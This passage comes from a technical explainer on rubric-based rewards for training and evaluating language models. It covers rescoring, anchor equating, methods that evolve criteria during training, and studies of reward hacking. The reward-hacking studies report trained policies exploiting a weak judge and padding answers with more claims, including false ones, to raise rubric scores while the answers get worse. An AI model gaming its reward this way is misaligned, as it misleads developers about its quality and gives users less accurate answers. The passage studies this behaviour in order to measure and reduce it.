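On version 2 of the rubric, the new model scores 65% and the old model's rescored answers get 52.5%, so the new model is 12.5 points better. The old model scored 80% on version 1, so the revision made the rubric 27.5 points harder for it. Comparing only the headline scores, 80% on version 1 and 65% on version 2, would make the new model look 15 points worse.

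Rescoring also shows when a rubric has become easier. If a developer changed criterion A of the fever rubric to require one warning sign instead of two, new answers might score higher even though no model had improved. The stored answers would score higher too, which would show that the easier criterion had raised the scores.

The comparison can still be unfair if the developer wrote the new criteria or prompts by studying the old model's failures, because part of the new model's lead may then come from how the developer chose the prompts. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer attacks than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it expected the earlier models to do worse because the attacks came from models it had instructed to break them.

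### Shared anchor items

If nobody kept the old answers and the old model is no longer available, the 20 criteria shared by both versions can still help compare scores between them. Exam boards, which write a new paper each year, often repeat some questions, called *anchor items*, and use them to put scores from different papers on one scale, a process called *equating*.

In the example, the new model meets 80% of the kept criteria and the old one met 70%, a 10-point lead on identical requirements. The simplest form of equating assumes that the new model would keep this lead across all of version 1 and so score 90% there. It scored 65% on version 2, so version 2 is treated as 25 points harder. Adding 25 points to a version 2 score gives a rough equivalent on version 1.

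The table shows that the new model would have scored 88%. The estimate is 2 points too high because the dropped criteria were nearly saturated and left little room for improvement. A constant adjustment like this is less reliable for models much stronger or weaker than the two used to calculate it.

Anchors also have to remain informative. Recent models all score about 95 on HealthBench's Consensus criteria, so as anchors these could hardly show an improvement, even though they apply to many conversations and physicians have tested them. Good anchors need a range of difficulty, including some criteria that today's best models fail.

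Exam boards can keep anchor questions secret, but many benchmarks publish their criteria. If a developer trains on the published anchors, the new model may improve on those criteria more than on anything else. Equating would then overstate both the model's progress and the difficulty of the benchmark's new version. Keeping some anchors private would reduce this risk, but outside researchers could no longer check the quality of those criteria.

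## Methods that rewrite criteria during training

A benchmark can wait months for its next version, but a policy in training can outgrow parts of its rubric within a hundred steps. Several methods therefore rewrite the criteria while training runs, using the answers the policy is writing at the time. Most follow the same loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A language model looks for a difference between them, or a fault in them, that no criterion covers.
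3. The model writes a criterion for what it found.
4. A filter removes criteria that are invalid, repeat others or fail to separate the answers.
5. The judge rescores the answers with the new rubric.
6. The training algorithm updates the policy, and the loop starts again.

Suppose one answer to the fever question says to wait at least four hours between doses of paracetamol, and another says to give more whenever the child feels hot. Both meet criteria A to E, so both score 17/17. The model in step 2 compares the answers and writes a criterion on the time between doses, and the next update favours the safer answer. However, comparing answers can't reveal an omission they all share.

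The methods differ mainly in which answers they compare and in how they keep bad criteria out.

### Comparing the policy with a control model

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from human-written rubrics and adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, each pairing a policy answer with a control answer, and turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then scores the policy's answers on the human-written and new criteria together. The new criteria apply only to that step, so the next time the prompt comes up, the comparison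 starts again from the human-written rubric.

The instructions forbid o3-mini from using its own knowledge, so every criterion must come from something in one of the two answers. If that answer contains a mistake, the criterion can repeat it. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. They say training should also reward an answer for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a false statement.

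They also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, of which the rubric contains only some. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would push the policy if it used the true quality, and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

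The square root measures how sensitive the policy's choice of answers is to changes in its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If the fever rubric lacks only a 5-point criterion on the time between doses, that total is 5, and adding the criterion reduces it to 0. The argument depends on the assumption that every new criterion really matters. A mistaken criterion, like the one about limewater, raises the limit by its weight.

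To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The first two results columns give average scores under fixed human-written rubrics for 487 general and 332 expert prompts not used in training. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's.

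| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Model-written | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the initial model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
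| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The extra criteria add about 2 points on the held-out prompts in both fields. This is fairly good evidence that they help, because the held-out rubrics were written by people and applied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training.

The result is much weaker evidence that updating criteria as the policy changes helps. When o3-mini wrote criteria from single answers, it read only the initial model's answers, so a developer could have written those criteria before training began. Training with them gave nearly as high scores on the held-out rubrics (62.9 and 40.9) as training with the criteria from comparisons.

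On AlpacaEval, the comparisons raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the gain was only 2 to 4 points after correcting for length. The fixed human-written rubrics had raised the uncorrected rate by 16 points without raising the corrected rate, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gains. On GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, the best version scored 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for the fixed human-written rubrics, a difference of about four questions out of 198.

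### Grounding criteria in retrieved evidence

A model that compares two answers from memory can't always tell which one has its facts right. The *DR Tulu* team therefore gives the criterion writer search results. Before training, software searches for documents on each question, and a language model turns them into *persistent* criteria that stay in the rubric for the whole run. (About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came with rubrics, which the team used instead.)

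At each step, the policy uses search to write eight answers to each question. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, then writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward a strength or new information that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalise a fault, such as copying passages word for word to improve the citation score. After GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers, the method deletes any evolving criterion on which all eight got the same score. It keeps the five whose scores have the highest standard deviation for the next time the question comes up.

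Search makes the criteria more specific. A language model classified 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones as stating a particular fact that an answer should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without search. Specificity matters because a policy can meet a vague criterion like "discusses benchmarks" by inventing benchmarks.

The negative criteria can catch faults that nobody would think to list in advance. The team trained a policy on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Some of the policy's answers contained Python code. This did not lower their score under a fixed criterion that only required answers to include the first paper on the technique. When the criteria could evolve, GPT-4.1 added one penalizing irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code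 as training went on.

Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most is questionable because it can discard important ones. If a share $p$ of the answers meets a yes/no criterion, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest when half of them do. A criterion on headings that four of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.50. A criterion on the time between doses matters far more, but if only one of the eight meets it, its standard deviation is 0.33 and the method could drop it. If none of the eight meets it, the method deletes it immediately, as it would a saturated criterion.

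The full training run took 4,000 steps over 70 days and started from a version of Qwen3-8B already trained to imitate about 16,000 of GPT-5's research sessions. It raised the average score on four benchmarks of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, and the HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. The evolving criteria account for little of this gain, since in a shorter comparison, training on the persistent criteria alone gave an average at most 2 points lower than training on both kinds, although the gap was still widening when the comparison ended.

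Using search to write the criteria may matter about as much as evolving them during training. In 500-step runs with fixed criteria, the average score rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with criteria written without search and to 56.7 with search-based criteria. On HealthBench, training on the criteria written without search lowered the policy's score from 37.5 to 34.8, while training on the search-based criteria barely changed it (37.9).

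### Replacing saturated criteria

A method that keeps adding and deleting criteria can discard some that still separate answers. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, change only the saturated ones. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of answer $i$ on criterion $j$ and $m_j$ the most that the criterion can give. The criteria that may change are

$$S = \{\, j : s_{ij} = m_j \text{ for every answer } i \,\}.$$

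After the policy has written eight answers and the judge has scored them, GPT-5.4 replaces up to three criteria in $S$. It looks for quality differences that the remaining criteria miss and writes a scale for each replacement, describing every whole-number score from 0 to $m_j$. The judge rescores the same eight answers on the replacements only, and the new scores count in that step's update. The other criteria keep their scores. Criteria that every answer fails stay in the rubric, because they may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet.

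RARE never changes the number of criteria or their maximum scores. If it replaced the saturated criterion C of the fever rubric, the new criterion would also be worth 3 points and the total would remain 17. This prevents the rubric from growing and keeps the weights of the remaining criteria the same, but the difficulty can change.

The researchers tried three kinds of replacement. *Positive* replacement uses criteria that reward a desired quality, such as "Explains clearly how often to give the medicine". *Negative* replacement uses criteria that name a fault, such as "Gives instructions that could lead to an overdose", and give full marks if the fault is absent and fewer the worse it is. *Mixed* replacement allows both.

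Their main task was writing video scripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed scripts from 930 videos, and GPT-5.4 turned these into 5,989 requests, of which 5,393 served for training and 596 for testing. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge. GPT-5.4 graded the final scripts on twelve fixed measures, such as causal logic and pacing. These are the averages on a scale of 0 to 100, over four training runs for each rubric method:

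| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, one per request | 72.0 |
| Fixed, one per type of video | 72.8 |
| Adapted from *DR Tulu* | 70.4 |
| RARE, positive replacements | 74.0 |
| RARE, mixed replacements | 74.6 |
| RARE, negative replacements | 75.8 |

Negative replacements beat the matching fixed rubrics by 3.8 points and the best fixed rubrics by 3.0. Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a fault works well because the policy can then fix the fault in any way that suits the request. In one case, all eight scripts of a ghost story contained everything the user had asked for. The replacement criterion tested whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script got full marks. Another revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure but left the haunting unexplained, and it got no marks.

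The version adapted from *DR Tulu* did worse than fixed rubrics. It ran without the original's search results and on a very different task, so the result is weak evidence about how the method performs on research reports. But it shows that adding criteria and keeping those whose scores vary most can be worse than not changing the rubric.

GPT-5.4's replacement criteria restored a difference between the eight answers in 78.2% of 3,336 revisions. Of the replacements that had lowered at least one answer's score and were still unchanged when the request came up again, 24.5% had become saturated, compared with 34.1% of positive replacements.

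A policy might also stop meeting a requirement once the criterion for it is replaced. To check this, Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts and scored them on the replaced criteria. Halfway through training, 86.6% of the scripts got full marks on all of them, and 90.4% did at the end. Scores below 100% could occur without any forgetting, because RARE replaces some criteria that the policy doesn't yet meet reliably. A policy that meets a criterion 90% of the time will produce eight successes in a row 43% of the time. The rise during the second half of training is some evidence against forgetting.

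Replacement is also cheap. It added 7.8% to the number of calls to other models.

### Building a memory of useful criteria

*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criterion writer fixed and changes its input. The method starts with a small set of questions that have expert answers, with eight questions in most of the experiments. Qwen3-32B proposes criteria, and GPT-4o scores the expert's answer and four model answers on each criterion. A criterion's value is the expert answer's score minus the average score of the model answers. A memory bank stores the criteria by category, and when the writer drafts a rubric for a new question, its input includes the highest-value criteria from every category.

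Once the memory stops improving, the researchers train a policy on the resulting rubrics and add its answers to the comparison. These answers meet the known criteria, so only new criteria can separate them from the expert's answers. One medical case involved a 69-year-old man whose stroke symptoms had begun five hours earlier. The trained policy gave a detailed answer but didn't clearly explain why removing the clot was better than dissolving it with a drug. The memory gained a criterion that rewards comparing the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

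The training rubrics rewarded the policy for resembling expert answers, and the test also used expert answers as the standard. OpenAI's o4-mini compared the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. On medical questions, the policy won 49.6% of comparisons when trained with the dataset's original rubrics, 56.0% when trained with the memory and 60.6% after adversarial training. On summaries of government reports, adversarial training raised the win rate only from 52.6% to 52.9%.

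Part of the medical gain may come from style. Before the adversarial round, the highest-valued criteria in the medical memory included avoiding markdown formatting and writing at most three paragraphs. They got high values because the experts wrote short plain text and the model didn't, which doesn't show whether patients would care about the difference.

### Training the criterion writer

Other methods train the model that writes the criteria at the same time as the policy. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model both to answer questions and to write criteria. For each question, the model writes eight answers, then reads them and writes four sets of new criteria. These supplement a fixed base rubric, and the method carries the best ones forward in a pool of up to ten criteria per question.

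A frozen copy of the model, taken before training, rejects criteria that are wrong, redundant or irrelevant. GPT-OSS-120B, also frozen, scores the answers on the rest. Leaving out some smaller penalties, each set of criteria earns the reward

$$R = \tilde{\rho} + r_{\text{meta}} + r_{\text{disc}} - p,$$

where $r_{\text{meta}}$ is the share of its criteria that the frozen copy accepts, $r_{\text{disc}}$ rewards criteria that separate the answers, and $p$ penalises long or numerous criteria. The term $\tilde{\rho}$ is a measure of consensus. It is high if the set scores the eight answers in much the same pattern as the other three sets do.

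The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 500 others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the physicians' criteria, and each figure is an average of three runs:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.19 |
| Fixed, model-written | 38.89 |
| Fixed, expert-written | 41.83 |
| Evolving, new criteria from an untrained Qwen3-8B | 39.53 |
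| Evolving, new criteria from GPT-4.1 | 42.25 |
| EvoRubric, starting from expert criteria | 44.64 |
| EvoRubric, starting from model-written criteria | 45.13 |

Adding evolving criteria to expert-written ones raised the score by 2.8 points, about as much as replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones. The evolving criteria therefore seem to cover something that physicians left out of the training rubrics. Starting from model-written criteria scored 0.5 points higher than starting from expert-written ones, but this difference is within the variation between runs.

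*EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate paper with almost the same name, trains a rubric generator and the policy against each other. Its tests include HealthBench Hard and a medical benchmark whose criteria were generated by language models. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and the rubrics in 50-step phases. It rewards criteria that help a small frozen judge tell answers apart, and it needs no human annotations. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), or RACE, also trains a Qwen3-8B rubric generator alongside the policy. It tests how well the generator's criteria separate answers under two judge settings.

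Good separation under both settings doesn't show that a criterion is worth having, since judges can agree on an irrelevant difference.

### When the generator and policy agree on a wrong standard

A rubric generator and a policy that learn from each other can converge on a wrong standard. Suppose the policy starts recommending cold baths for fever. If the generator makes the same error, it writes a criterion that rewards cold baths, and the policy recommends them more often. Rewards rise, and nothing in the training loop shows that the advice has become worse.

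Each method relies on something outside the loop to prevent this:

| Method | Writer of new criteria | What limits them | Main independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | o3-mini | Human-written criteria stay in the rubric | Held-out human-written rubrics |
| *DR Tulu* | GPT-4.1 | Search results and persistent criteria | Benchmarks with rubrics that people wrote or checked |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Unsaturated criteria stay unchanged | 60 blind human comparisons |
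| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Expert answers | A model judge with expert answers |
| Guan and colleagues | The policy itself | A frozen copy of the initial policy and a fixed base rubric | Physicians' rubrics and 50 blind human comparisons |

Expert answers and search results carry information that the models may lack, but a frozen copy of the initial policy adds none. The frozen copy keeps the standard from shifting as the policy changes, but it has all the misconceptions that the policy had at the start. If the initial policy recommended cold baths for fever, for example, the frozen copy would accept a criterion that rewards this advice. Consensus adds little protection, since four sets of criteria from one model can all contain the same mistake.

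Guan and colleagues measured the problem directly. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics reviewed the pool of new criteria for 20 questions after each of four passes through the training data:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid criteria, with the frozen copy | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Invalid criteria, without it | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

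The frozen copy clearly helps, but the share of invalid criteria still rose at every review. The counts in the first row are small, rising from 2 of 185 to 8 of 157. The generator may have been learning what the frozen copy accepts, and the frozen copy's judgments matched the annotators' only 78.5% of the time. Selection could also contribute, because criteria leave the pool once every answer meets them, and unreasonable ones may remain because the policy never fully satisfies them. The share of criteria that were valid, distinct and absent from the base rubric fell from 89% to 75%.

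The policy trained without the frozen copy scored 43.13 on HealthBench, higher than the policy trained with fixed expert criteria, although 39% of its new criteria were invalid by the end of training. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, it scored 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. A good score on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that the training criteria were sound. Some of the invalid criteria rewarded length, which could easily have helped on HealthBench, where longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

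### Training curves with a moving reward

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting its average reward, but the plot becomes hard to interpret if the criteria change. When Tian and colleagues replaced saturated criteria with negative ones, eight scripts that had received full marks averaged 82% on the new criteria. If a generator wrote easier criteria instead, the policy would seem to improve even if it had learned nothing.

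A higher reward does not always indicate a better policy. *DR Tulu* trained one policy directly from Qwen3-8B and another from the version that had already been trained to imitate GPT-5. The first earned higher rewards in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. The paper suggests that this policy may have learned to produce what the training judge scores highly, or that the benchmarks' rubrics may reward different things from the training rubrics. Within a single run, higher rewards usually came with better benchmark results.

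The simplest remedy is to plot scores under criteria that never change. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on the held-out human-written rubrics ten times per pass through the training data. Guan and colleagues plotted scores under the base rubric, a less independent measure because it is also part of the reward.

Tian and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single revision, using a version of RARE in which all requests for the same type of video share a rubric. They copied the policy just before the first revision, trained one copy on the old rubric and the other on the new one for 20 steps each, and graded both on the twelve fixed measures. The copy with the new rubric was 0.12 points ahead after five steps and 0.79 points ahead after 20. The revision therefore caused the improvement, at least in these runs, but the effect is small.

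### Held-out rubrics and human comparisons

Most of the gains in this section are differences in model judges' scores. In RARE's main test, GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, the initial rubrics and the replacement criteria, and graded the final scripts. So the policy could have learned to write scripts that GPT-5.4 rates highly instead of better ones.

Fixed expert rubrics reduce this risk because training can't change their criteria. Rezaei and colleagues tested on held-out rubrics of this kind, and *DR Tulu*, *EvoRubric* and *EvoRubrics* used HealthBench. A model still decides whether each answer meets the criteria, so it helps if that model had no part in training. Both Rezaei and colleagues and Guan and colleagues used a judge from another company. *DR Tulu* used GPT-4.1 both to write its evolving criteria and to judge answers on HealthBench.

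Expert rubrics can still miss real improvements, which people who compare whole answers could notice if they know enough about the subject.

Tian and colleagues had five doctoral students in computer science compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. A majority preferred the script from RARE with negative replacements in 38 pairs and the one from fixed rubrics in 13, with nine ties or split votes. The difference is too large to put down to chance, and it makes the concern about GPT-5.4's taste much less serious. The students weren't screenwriters, but viewers can tell without training whether an ending makes sense.

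The human evidence for EvoRubric is weaker. Three annotators compared its answers to 50 medical questions with those of two other policies. An untrained Qwen3-8B had written the new criteria for the first policy, and GPT-4.1 had written them for the second. Overall, the annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer to the first policy's on 21 questions and the reverse on 14. Against the second policy, the count was 24 to 19. Both margins could easily be due to chance. EvoRubric's answers were clearly more concise and relevant, but the annotators more often rated the other policies' answers as more complete. They found no clear difference in factual accuracy.

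## What happens when a model is trained on incomplete criteria

If a rubric omits a criterion, training doesn't directly reward or penalize the quality that criterion would have measured. That quality may improve anyway, because a policy that gets better at answering questions often improves in several ways at once. It can also get worse if neglecting it helps the policy meet more of the written criteria.

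### A theory of omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when a quality omitted from the criteria should get worse. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. An AI agent's reward increases with only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

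The paper's first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum there. The proof is that otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one and earn more reward, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a service that recommends content and has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16, and no attribute can fall below 0. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and the agent raises both evenly, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the agent can still increase its reward,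 so it continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, large changes in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, which happens if each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, there is then a minimum for that attribute at which full optimization leaves the person below that level.

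Rubric training only partly meets these conditions. Readers have limited attention and answers have a maximum length, so content that meets more criteria competes with conciseness. Accuracy and completeness compete less directly, and a weak policy may improve both. The proof also assumes that the reward can always increase, but a rubric score cannot exceed 1. A policy that scores 17/17 on the fever rubric cannot raise its score by sacrificing accuracy, although policies rarely meet every criterion on long rubrics. Developers also stop training well before the optimum.

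Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. The agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person can keep changing which attributes the reward includes, as the methods in the previous section do with criteria. The second way is guaranteed to work only if the agent moves slowly and wastes nothing. The person must also reward whichever attributes matter most at the moment, which they can't do if they haven't noticed that one of those attributes is missing.

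### A reward that no fixed rubric can predict

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove in *CARMO* that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is a possible true reward that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. A linear prediction of that reward from the rubric score would be no more accurate than always guessing the reward's average.

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of possible rewards. A finite set of criteria spans only some of the space's dimensions, so some reward is always at right angles to every criterion.

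The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that anyone cares about it. For the fever rubric, it could be close to a reward for answers with an even number of letters. The theorem applies equally to excellent and useless rubrics, so it gives little indication of how much a typical rubric misses.

Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, but it applies to those criteria too. If a model writes five criteria for every prompt, each answer still gets five verdicts, and some reward is uncorrelated with all five. The researchers say the theorem gives insight into how fixed criteria fail but doesn't refute how well such criteria perform in practice. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much training on incomplete criteria harms answers.

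### Judge error and omission

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving, for two reasons. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but be bad in a way that none of them covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RubricHub's rubrics on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, it trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each subject.

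Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated the weighted share that the whole panel rejected:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is a criterion's weight, $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three stronger judges mark it as unmet.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
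|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the medical policy's apparent improvement late in training with the weak judge was therefore not real. The share of new credits given by mistake may have risen partly because real improvement slowed while the number of judging mistakes stayed constant, which would be less worrying. But the answers also got worse. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge ended at 0.316.

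Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 cases in the four runs where a judge wrongly credited a criterion. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might therefore prevent up to a third of the mistakes with either judge.

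Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software compares how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\right].$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, $y$ an answer written with the rubric in view and $\pi$ the policy. The average is taken per token, and a value near 0 means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric in view. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong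 judge, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, although the answers were getting worse in ways the rubrics didn't measure.

### Higher scores and worse answers

To find those changes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare that run's final policy with the untrained model, once with the rubrics and once without them. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

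The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy improved at what the rubrics mostly measured and got worse at nearly everything else, which is roughly what the theory of omitted attributes predicts. In a classification of 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria held 8.6%, while the rest fitted neither category. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

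The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which are much easier to learn than medicine. These rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while criteria that required a specific fact rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

The fever rubric has the same weakness, because all five criteria are presence-based. Suppose three of four sampled answers meet A, B, C and E and say nothing false. The fourth is longer and meets all five, but it falsely claims that a fever of 39 °C causes brain damage unless the parent brings it down within a day, which could frighten a parent into giving too much medicine. The table shows how training treats these answers with the original rubric and with an added criterion, "Makes a false medical claim", worth −5.

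| Answers | Original score | Advantage | Score with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three without the aspirin warning | 14/17 | −0.58 | 14/17 | +0.58 |
| One with the warning and the false claim | 17/17 | +1.73 | 12/17 | −1.73 |

The original rubric pushes the policy toward the misleading answer because it rewards the extra content that comes with the false claim, though not the claim itself.

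Something similar probably happened in the experiment. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, checkpoints whose answers met more presence-based criteria also tended to produce more claims and more false claims. But meeting these criteria had almost no correlation with the *share* of claims that were false (−0.008). The answers therefore seem to have contained more false claims because they contained more claims overall, not because each claim was less reliable.

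### How strong the evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their explanation is correlational. They didn't train a policy on the same rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, which would test it directly.

Their HealthBench comparison doesn't settle the question either. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges never saw them, so the smaller fall must come from something other than the balance of the criteria, such as the questions.

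The judges' instructions also favour the untrained model's shorter answers. When rating answers without a rubric, the judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medicine, but a patient who values thoroughness might disagree with the overall verdict, though not with the finding that accuracy fell. All the judges were language models. On a separate set of answers, each panel member's verdicts on individual criteria matched experts' with a macro-F1 of about 0.8, but nobody checked the whole-answer preferences against people's.

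Each setting had only one training run, but later work makes chance an unlikely explanation for the medical result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B three times on RubricHub's medical rubrics with a different judge. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where it had a clear preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

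However, the effect isn't universal. Both judges preferred the trained policies in writing and dialogue. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90% of pairs. Since two capable judges can reach opposite conclusions without a rubric, a single model's overall preference is weak evidence of which answers are better.

### What each remedy can fix

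Some proposed remedies make the judge more accurate, and others change what earns a reward. Only the second kind of change can make up for a missing criterion:

| Remedy | Effect on judge error | Effect on omission |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Reduces it | None |
| Penalties and failure clauses | Little | Cover the faults they describe |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | Little | None by themselves, but easy criteria make up less for important ones |
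| Random removal of criteria during training | Reduces the policy's use of it | None |
| Checks for evidence in the answer | Reduce it | Partial, if they also cover the rest of the answer |

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality in medicine from 2.26 to 0.95 points. In science, the fall was only 0.31 points, but the trained policy still won just 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

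### Adding penalties

The most direct way to fix a rubric that omits a fault is to add a penalty for it, but someone has to think of the fault first. A broad penalty, such as the one for false medical claims, covers many mistakes but depends on the judge's medical knowledge. A narrow one, such as "Says that a fever of 39 °C causes brain damage", is easy to apply but misses every other false claim.

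There is little evidence that general penalties help. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes adding criteria against reward hacking when training a model to follow instructions. Without these criteria, the model tended to write overlong answers or add irrelevant material that misled the judge. Its answers were more coherent and relevant when the criteria were included, but the comparison was qualitative and didn't measure how much they helped. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing criteria for pitfalls that a model had guessed in advance made no difference.

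Penalties are more promising when they are based on mistakes in actual answers, as in RubricArmor and *DR Tulu*. However, neither method can penalise a fault that its models don't detect.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

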